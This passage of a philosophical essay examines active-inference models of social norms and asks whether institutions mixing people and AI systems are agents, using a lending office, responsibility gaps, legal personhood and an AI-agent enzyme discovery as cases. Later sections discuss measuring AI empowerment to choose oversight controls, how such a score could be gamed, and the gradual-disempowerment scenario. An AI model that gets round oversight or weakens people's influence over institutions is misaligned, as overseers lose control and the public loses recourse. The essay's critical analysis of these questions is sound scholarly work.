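G is the plan's expected free energy, and the second term measures how well the cue fits the hypothesis that this plan is the expected one. Suppose the expected free energy of staying late at the office is 1 nat worse for an employee than that of going home. Without a cue, she stays 27% of the time. Then she sees that all her colleagues are still at their desks, which is nine times as likely if staying is expected as if going home is. She now stays 77% of the time. The expected free energy of staying has not improved, so the formula allows for people who comply with a norm that does them no good. It also separates the pressure to conform from the person's other preferences, which partly answers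 Colombo's complaint about blurred distinctions.

Power also affects beliefs. The paper measures agreement between two people by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their beliefs, and points out that one person may change their belief much more than the other to reach agreement. Suppose a manager gives a project a 90% chance of success, an engineer gives it 30%, and after a few meetings both say 85%. The divergence between their beliefs is now zero, but the divergence between the manager's new and old beliefs is only 0.01 nats, compared with 0.65 for the engineer. The engineer may have moved further because the manager had more power, or because the manager had better evidence. To tell which, a researcher would have to know what evidence each of them had. Knowing whether the project succeeded would also help.

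To describe whole groups, the paper uses the idea of a free-energy equilibrium, borrowed from game theory. This is a combination of plans in which everyone is minimizing their own free energy. A group can have many equilibria, and it may settle into one where a handful of people control the others to their detriment. The families in the marriage example are in a similar trap, although the harm there doesn't require a few people to control the rest.

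Albarracin and her co-authors leave the question of what makes one equilibrium more desirable than another to future research. That research will need a standard from outside the theory, because everyone is minimizing free energy in every equilibrium. They recommend hierarchies that are transparent and open to challenge, but warn against deriving an "ought" from social dynamics. Their recommendation is a political judgement, and I think a sensible one. The mathematics can help describe who influences whom, but people still have to decide which kinds of influence are acceptable.

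### Freedom and equality as kinds of uncertainty

Groups and their members may also benefit from different amounts of variety. Hoey (2021), in *Equality and Freedom as Uncertainty in Groups*, models people who each try to fit in with their group and with their own model of the world. A diverse group can absorb a newcomer easily because it already copes with many kinds of people, but the newcomer has a harder time because there are more kinds of people to understand. In this model, individuals therefore lean towards uniformity while the group benefits from variety, contrary to the familiar view that society pushes its members to conform.

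Hoey (2025), in *Social organization as the collective management of uncertainty*, develops this into a three-way trade-off. Each person has a model with a concrete level, which covers particular people and events, and an abstract level, which covers general types and feelings about them. Three variances, α², γ² and δ², set how much variety the model tolerates in its different parts. In the simplest version, free energy is lowest when their sum matches the actual variance of what the person observes:

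σ² = α² + γ² + δ²

If the environment fixes the total of the three variances at 9 and each is 3, reducing one to 1 means the other two must add up to 8. Hoey links the variances to three kinds of freedom. Positive freedom is having opportunities to act, republican freedom is the absence of coercion by threats or force, and negative freedom is the absence of more abstract social constraints, such as a fixed group identity.

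Two sides in a long conflict, for example, can gain security by giving up any of the three kinds of freedom. They can give up positive freedom by agreeing on laws that everyone must follow. One side can conquer the other and force it to conform, which sacrifices republican freedom. Or they can separate into two territories and insist on their differences, but then people lose the negative freedom to redefine who they are.

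In Hoey's model, less freedom of any kind goes with more equality, because people become more alike. This is an unusual sense of equality, since citizens with equal legal rights may lead very different lives. Few egalitarians would admire the equality of prisoners in identical cells. The model's variances therefore don't support the general claim that a society has to sacrifice freedom to treat its members as equals.

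Hoey argues that a group can function with any balance among the three, provided that its members share it, and concludes that there is no longer a right or wrong balance. This doesn't follow, because one arrangement may still be better than another when both can last. The conquered side in the example has good reason to prefer the agreement on laws. Hoey also expects groups to ostracize members who strike a different balance, so the remaining members may agree partly because those who disagreed had to leave.

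Hoey himself proposed the link between variances and freedoms, and the two-level model doesn't require it. He suggests testing such applications by learning the model's parameters from data. A test of the trade-off would also need separate measures of the three freedoms. A reform that increased all three without changing how variable people's surroundings are would be evidence against the trade-off.

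## Treating institutions of people and AI systems as agents

The examples so far involved only people, but AI systems now do part of the work in many institutions. In a bank's lending office, for instance, an AI system may estimate the risk of each loan while people set the policy and answer complaints. An office like this is a mixed institution, an organization in which people and AI systems share the work and the decisions.

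Treating the office as an agent can mean several things. An analyst may predict what it will do from its beliefs and goals. A court may hold it responsible for a bad decision. A legislature may make it a legal person, or people may come to think that its interests count morally. A regulator may oversee it as one system instead of checking each assessor and program separately. We usually treat adult humans in most of these ways at once, but a reason for one kind of treatment isn't necessarily a reason for the others.

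### Predicting what a lending office will do

On paper, the definitions of sensory, internal and active states fit a lending office fairly well.

| Type of state | In the lending office |
|---|---|
| External | Applicants' incomes, debts and future repayments |
| Sensory | Application forms, credit reports, records of payments received |
| Internal | Estimates of risk and the lending policy |
| Active | Offers, refusals, interest rates and transfers of money |

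Suppose a loan earns the bank £1,000 if the customer repays it and costs £6,000 if she doesn't. A lending office that aims to make money should lend whenever it puts the chance of default below 14.3%. If the bank's own borrowing becomes more expensive and the profit on a good loan drops to £500, the limit falls to 7.7%. An analyst who knows the office's estimates and its goal can predict which applicants it will start to refuse, without knowing whether people or programs made the estimates.

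The analyst can also predict some of the office's experiments. Suppose a new kind of applicant appears, and the office thinks default rates of 5% and 25% are equally likely. The average is 15%, so at the original profit each loan would lose £50 on average. But the office learns nothing about repayment from people it refuses, and if the true rate is 5%, later loans will earn £650 each. An office that plans ahead may therefore make a few trial loans. Expected free energy and long-run profit both give it a reason to make them, so the loans would be evidence of planning rather than of free energy in particular.

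The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this way of predicting things the intentional stance, and counts anything we can usefully predict with it as an intentional system. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, treats such predictability only as evidence that something meets his and Pettit's conditions for agency. He regards group agents as AI systems whose hardware is social instead of electronic. On that view, an office that replaces an assessor with a program has changed its hardware but may still be an agent.

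List also argues for taking group agency literally. He holds that if we need a property to explain something, we have a provisional reason to think the property is real. So if we can't explain the behaviour of some organized groups without ascribing agency to them, we have a provisional reason to think those groups are agents. He doesn't count the pedestrians on a street as a group agent, because calling them one explains nothing.

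This route from the modelling claim to the strong claim is more promising than the one through Markov blankets, but treating the office as an agent must be indispensable, which is a much higher standard than being useful. It meets that standard only if no account of the office's assessors, programs and rules explains its decisions equally well. That may be harder to show for a mixed office than for a human one, because an account of the mixed office's members is easier to build. An investigator can give a program the same file a thousand times with one detail changed, but can't do this with an assessor who remembers the last file.

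Some philosophers doubt the conclusion for human groups too. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, asks whether groups really exist, and contrasts List and Pettit's theory with an evolutionary account, drawn from the psychologist Michael Tomasello, of how individuals synchronize their intentions. Even if that question stays open, the modelling claim is enough to justify treating groups as agents for prediction, as long as the predictions are good.

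### Replacing the staff with copies of one model

Suppose, unrealistically, that 101 assessors vote on each application and that each is right 60% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If the bank replaces them all with identical copies of one model that is also right 60% of the time, the copies all make the same mistakes, so the majority is right only 60% of the time, even though each copy is as accurate as the assessor it replaced.

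The majority's accuracy starts to fall long before the last person leaves the group. The table gives that accuracy when some voters are identical copies and the rest are independent people.

| Copies among the 101 voters | Majority is right |
|---|---|
| None | 98% |
| 11 | 91% |
| 21 | 71% |
| 31 | 61% |
| 101 | 60% |

With 31 copies, the 70 people are still a large majority of the voters. But they can outvote the copies only if at least 51 of them agree, which rarely happens when the copies are wrong.

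Agreement among the copies is also weaker evidence than agreement among independent assessors. If good and bad applicants are equally common, a vote of 56 to 45 among independent assessors is right 99% of the time, while a vote of 101 to 0 among the copies is right 60% of the time. A manager who takes unanimity as a sign of confidence will therefore put more trust in the copies' vote, even though it is less likely to be right.

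Real copies may differ a little, because they can receive different instructions or because their answers are partly random. Suppose that in 20% of cases a flaw in the model's training makes every copy wrong, and that in the other 80% each copy is independently right 75% of the time. Each copy is then right 60% of the time overall, as before, and the majority is right about 80% of the time. Adding another thousand copies wouldn't raise that figure, but adding a few good assessors who don't share the flaw might.

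Copies also weaken any Markov blanket around the office. If a rival bank rents the same model, an observer can learn how this office will judge an unusual applicant by watching the rival, without seeing this office's forms or letters. The developer can also change every copy with an update that bypasses the application forms. We could count the developer as part of the boundary or the inside, but the unit would then no longer be the bank's lending office.

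Staffing an office with copies of one AI model also weakens the case for group agency. A court can reach a verdict that most of its judges reject, because the judges disagree about the premises. Identical copies given the same file never disagree, so their collective verdict is the model's verdict. Any judgement that belongs to the office rather than the model has to come from the office's rules and remaining staff.

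### Who answers for a refused loan

Suppose the office refuses a woman a mortgage because many people in her postcode defaulted ten years ago, and she loses the house she was buying. The developer tested the model carefully, the bank followed the developer's instructions, and nobody intended the result. List would call this a possible responsibility gap. A person who made the same decision would be responsible for it, but here no one is fully responsible.

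Such gaps existed before AI. List gives the example of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, but the courts never assigned responsibility in proportion to the harm. List thinks holding the company itself responsible might have closed the gap. In *Group Responsibility* (2019), he uses the same reasoning to support civil and even criminal liability for corporations.

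As List points out, a responsibility gap is not enough to make something responsible, or we could blame a hurricane for the damage it does. He argues that a responsible entity must be able to judge whether its choices are right or wrong and respond to those judgements, have access to the information needed to make them, and control what it chooses.

A good model of the office could help establish what information it had and what else it could have done. But free energy doesn't measure whether the office can recognize a moral reason, so the modelling claim doesn't settle whether the office is responsible. The strong claim doesn't settle this either, because a dog may well be an agent with beliefs and goals, and we don't hold it responsible in the way we hold its owner responsible.

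Firms can meet List's moral condition through their procedures, for example with an ethics committee that hears complaints and can change the policy. In a mixed office, if the woman's appeal goes to another copy of the model with the same file and instructions, it will fail for the same reason as her application. But if it goes to someone who can ask why a stranger's ten-year-old default should count against her, and who can reverse the decision, the office can at least respond to a moral argument.

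List proposes that regulators permit autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system itself, or its legal representatives, can be held responsible and have the money or insurance to cover it. Where that is unrealistic, he suggests strict liability, under which the owner or operator pays for harm even when not at fault. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a comment on his article, objects that requiring "moral" AI is too onerous, because it is technically difficult and there are other ways to check a system's quality. It adds that an agreement to transfer liability can plausibly fill a gap only if there is an independent reason to hold the group responsible.

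The objection about transfers is a good one when it comes to blame, because a contract can't make a bank guilty of something it didn't do. But a legislature can still require the bank to compensate the woman because it profits from the lending and can insure itself more easily than she can. Those reasons don't depend on whether the bank, the model or the two together are an agent.

List also holds the people involved responsible to the extent that they knowingly carried out the decision, authorized it, or designed the system that made it. A director who approved the use of old postcode data can't excuse herself by blaming the software. It is less settled whether a mixed group can also be to blame as a group. David Storrs-Fox gave a talk on this question at a workshop listed in the University of Oxford's *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency* (2025).

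### Legal personhood and moral weight

The bank is already a legal person, so it can own a building and the woman can sue it. List calls such rights derivative because they exist to serve the interests of others. A university can sign contracts because this helps it to teach and do research, and it would have no claim to the right if that stopped being useful to anyone. List thinks legislators could extend derivative rights to AI systems on the same terms, but he suspects that these systems don't meet the terms while their autonomy is limited.

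A 2017 report for the European Parliament recommended exploring a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, so that they could be liable for damage. Pope Leo XIV warned against such a status in an address to AI scientists at the Vatican on 30 October 2026. According to Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*, he said that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility and "leaving those who suffer harm to confront a faceless entity".

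List answers this kind of worry by arguing that a company's legal personhood doesn't absolve its directors, and an AI system's wouldn't absolve its makers and operators. This is true if the AI system's liability is added to theirs. If it replaces theirs, the Pope's warning is well justified. Suppose a safety check costs a bank £200,000 and reduces the chance of a £5 million harm from 10% to 2%. The check saves £400,000 on average, so a bank that would have to pay for the harm should carry it out. If the liability instead falls on an AI "person" with assets of £100,000, and the bank can lose only those assets, the check saves the bank just £8,000 on average, and the bank has no financial reason to carry it out. The victims would recover at most 2% of their loss.

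So the disagreement is largely about what a particular law would do, and evidence about agency has little bearing on it. Legislators have made companies legal persons without establishing that they were agents, and they could deny that status to a very capable AI system because granting it would leave the system's victims worse off.

List proposes that something can matter morally for its own sake only if it has, or could have, conscious experiences. He thinks that existing corporations lack the dense internal feedback that neuroscientists associate with consciousness, and in 2021 he said the same of the AI systems of the time. Theories of consciousness disagree about what it requires, so his evidence is open to revision, but the moral premise is widely shared. Under that premise, a lending office doesn't matter morally for its own sake just because its free energy is low. If the programs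 in the office became conscious, they might matter in this way, as the human staff do, but it wouldn't follow that the office did.

### Sharing a model without sharing its mistakes

Some advocates of active inference would like to design institutions that mix people and AI systems. In *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* (2022), Friston and colleagues propose "ecosystems" of natural and artificial intelligences, defining intelligence as a system's capacity to generate evidence for its own existence. Shared forms of intelligence would emerge as people and machines communicated, nested inside one another as in variational neuroethology. Shared stories and goals would hold these groups together because, in active inference terms, the members would share parts of the same generative model.

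*Toward Design of Synthetic Active Inference Agents by Mere Mortals* (2023) endorsed this vision but acknowledged that the underlying technology was "currently not yet available". Developers have since built large teams of AI agents using language models instead of purpose-built active inference agents.

Everyone in the lending office needs the same definition of "default" and the same understanding of the bank's aims, but sharing estimates is riskier. Suppose the software wrongly refuses 100 good applicants, and a human reviewer who thinks independently catches 70 of these errors, leaving 30. Another reviewer learned the job by studying the software's past decisions, so she shares the blind spot that caused 60 of the errors. If she catches 70% of the other 40, she leaves 72 uncaught, and the office does its job worse even though its members have more of a model in common.

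Overseeing the office as one system is the right way to find faults like this, since each reviewer might look competent when examined alone. This oversight doesn't require the strong claim, just as engineers oversee a power grid as one system without thinking that it wants anything. The modelling claim can help if it lets the regulator predict what will happen when the bank changes a rule or adds a reviewer. It can't determine how many wrongful refusals are too many, because that depends on what people owe the applicants.

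### Measuring agency to choose the controls

Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), who include Friston, propose in *Active Inference* that active inference be used to measure how much agency an AI system has, and that the controls be matched to the result. They define an agent as something whose actions rest on its own beliefs and desires, follow rationally from its understanding of the world, and can be explained by an observer who traces them back to those beliefs and desires. An active inference model contains explicit beliefs and preferences, so an observer can inspect every step.

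As a measure they use empowerment, which is the most information that a choice of action could carry about the next observation:

Empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; O′)

Here A is the action, O′ is the next observation, I is the mutual information between them, and the maximum is over every possible way of choosing actions. If three actions lead to three different observations, empowerment is log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits. If they all lead to the same observation, it is zero.

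They calculated this for a simulated agent in a T-shaped maze. One arm, chosen at random, holds cheese and the other gives an electric shock. A cue at the bottom of the maze shows which arm has the cheese. The agent can go left, right or to the cue, but it can't leave an arm once it enters.

| Position of the agent | Options with different expected results | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | Two, because left and right look the same | 1 bit |
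| In either arm | One | 0 bits |
| At the cue | Three | 1.585 bits |

Going to the cue therefore increases the agent's control as well as its knowledge. Wilson and colleagues conclude that overseers can govern a system with no empowerment only through physical constraints, while a system with high empowerment requires controls that work through norms and preferences.

The calculation is sound, but the conclusion about governance doesn't follow from it. The same agent gets all three scores depending on where it stands in the maze, so the measure describes the agent's situation at least as much as the agent. A lending office that can approve, refuse or refer an application also has 1.585 bits of empowerment. If head office starts turning every approval into a refusal, the office has 1 bit, though its staff and software are as capable as before. External constraints still work on the office,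 just as a trap in the maze reduces the agent's empowerment to zero.

A better argument for paying attention to preferences is that nobody can write a rule for every action open to a very capable system. That argument doesn't need a score in bits. Wilson and colleagues also recognize that the score depends on what we count as an observation. In a standard version of the same maze, which records the agent's position separately, empowerment is already at its maximum at the start. Anyone who applied the measure to a bank would have to choose which consequences to record, and a bank that wanted lighter controls would have a motive to choose the ones that gave it a favorable score.

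Their criterion of rationality also excludes very little. An active inference agent is always rational relative to its own model, so a modeller can attribute any strange decision to a strange belief or preference. It would be more useful to know whether the office changes its lending when someone changes the effects of its loans.

### When an institution needs people less

In the examples of harmful norms, people suffered even though institutions depended on them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) considers what happens as that dependence shrinks. Governments and firms serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. If AI systems take over more of these roles, people lose some of their influence, and the institutions may gradually stop serving them. The paper argues that this could happen through ordinary incentives, without a sudden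 leap in AI capabilities or a hostile AI, and that it could end in an existential catastrophe.

Suppose a manager at a lending office orders its 101 assessors to refuse applicants of a certain religion. If each assessor has a 1% chance of reporting the order, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 64%. If 101 copies of one AI model replace them, and the copies all decide the same way, a model with a 1% chance of reporting the order leaves the overall chance at 1%. A model that was very likely to refuse such orders would be a better safeguard than the staff were, but the safeguard would depend on one developer's choices.

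The argument doesn't assume that institutions are agents, since each bank can replace its staff simply because its competitors have. Measuring the bank's free energy wouldn't give a warning either, because an institution can stay in its preferred states while the people around it fare worse. The modelling claim could still be of some use, because a researcher could check whether the bank's policy responds when customers or employees want something different, and whether that response weakens as the software takes over.

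*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes scenarios of this kind, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming that AI technology will keep progressing without interruption. That assumption is important for a forecast about the whole of society. It matters less for an office that has already handed its assessments to software, because the office has lost the people who might have objected, even if AI improves no further.

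A more serious doubt is whether institutions serve people only as far as the institutions need them. Hospices care for patients who will never repay them, and Norway has remained democratic despite its large oil income, although many other governments that depend on oil are much less accountable to their citizens. Norway had strong courts and elections before it had oil, which suggests that the order matters, and that people would do better to secure their legal rights over mixed institutions while those institutions still need them.

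### Who found the enzyme system

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced in September that agents running on Claude, the company's AI model, had discovered an unusual reverse transcriptase in viruses that infect bacteria. Reverse transcriptases are enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Next to this one's gene was a row of regularly spaced repeats, somewhat like those of CRISPR, the bacterial system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. The function of the new system is still unknown.

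Zhang Mengran (2026), in *AI智能体自主发现未知酶系统*, a report for China's *Science and Technology Daily*, describes how people wrote one prompt asking for interesting new reverse transcriptases, and about 950 AI agents then worked in parallel for 21 hours. The agents narrowed nearly 200,000 enzymes down to about 3,500 candidate systems and then to 20. One agent noticed repeated sequences in the raw DNA beside one of the enzymes, compared them with known families, searched the literature and passed the case to people for review. Human scientists then showed in the laboratory that the repeats produce a set of distinct short RNAs.

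There is a dispute over how much people guided the search. Anthropic wrote that Claude had "only high-level direction from our scientists", but the same announcement describes a method in which agents and people collaborate at every step. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reported that a team at the University of Copenhagen had been sharing its research with Claude, and that one of its experts said the finding matched their work.

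Information may have crossed the agents' boundary by a route other than the prompt and the DNA databases, such as the Copenhagen team's exchanges with Claude or further hints from people running the search. Matching results alone don't settle whether it did, because two groups searching the same public data for the same kind of oddity may well find the same one. A better test would be to rerun the search with a model whose training ended before the Copenhagen team began sharing its research, and with a vaguer prompt written by someone who had never heard of the repeats. If the agents still found the repeats, both kinds of hidden guidance would look much less important.

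There is good evidence that a single agent noticed the tandem repeats. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues used session transcripts to show that Claude recognized the repeats by reading the DNA directly. They also traced this behaviour to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA.

The evidence that the 950 agents formed one larger agent is much weaker. If each had a 0.3% chance of coming across the repeats and recognizing them, there would be a 94% chance that at least one did so, even without any communication between them. Copies of one model were useful here, unlike in the vote on loans, because they could divide up the data and one success was enough. They would still all have missed anything that Claude cannot recognize.

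The laboratory as a whole, including its people and AI systems, has a better claim to be an agent. Its members chose the problem, and it followed up a surprising observation with an experiment designed to explain it. An analyst could predict its next steps from what it knows and wants to find out, such as looking for whatever the short RNAs bind to. None of this gives the laboratory moral weight of its own, and a correct prediction wouldn't make it responsible for anything.

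Responsibility is simpler to assign. The paper's title credits autonomous AI agents with the discovery, but all six listed authors are people at Anthropic, two of whom a scientist can write to about a mistake in the paper.
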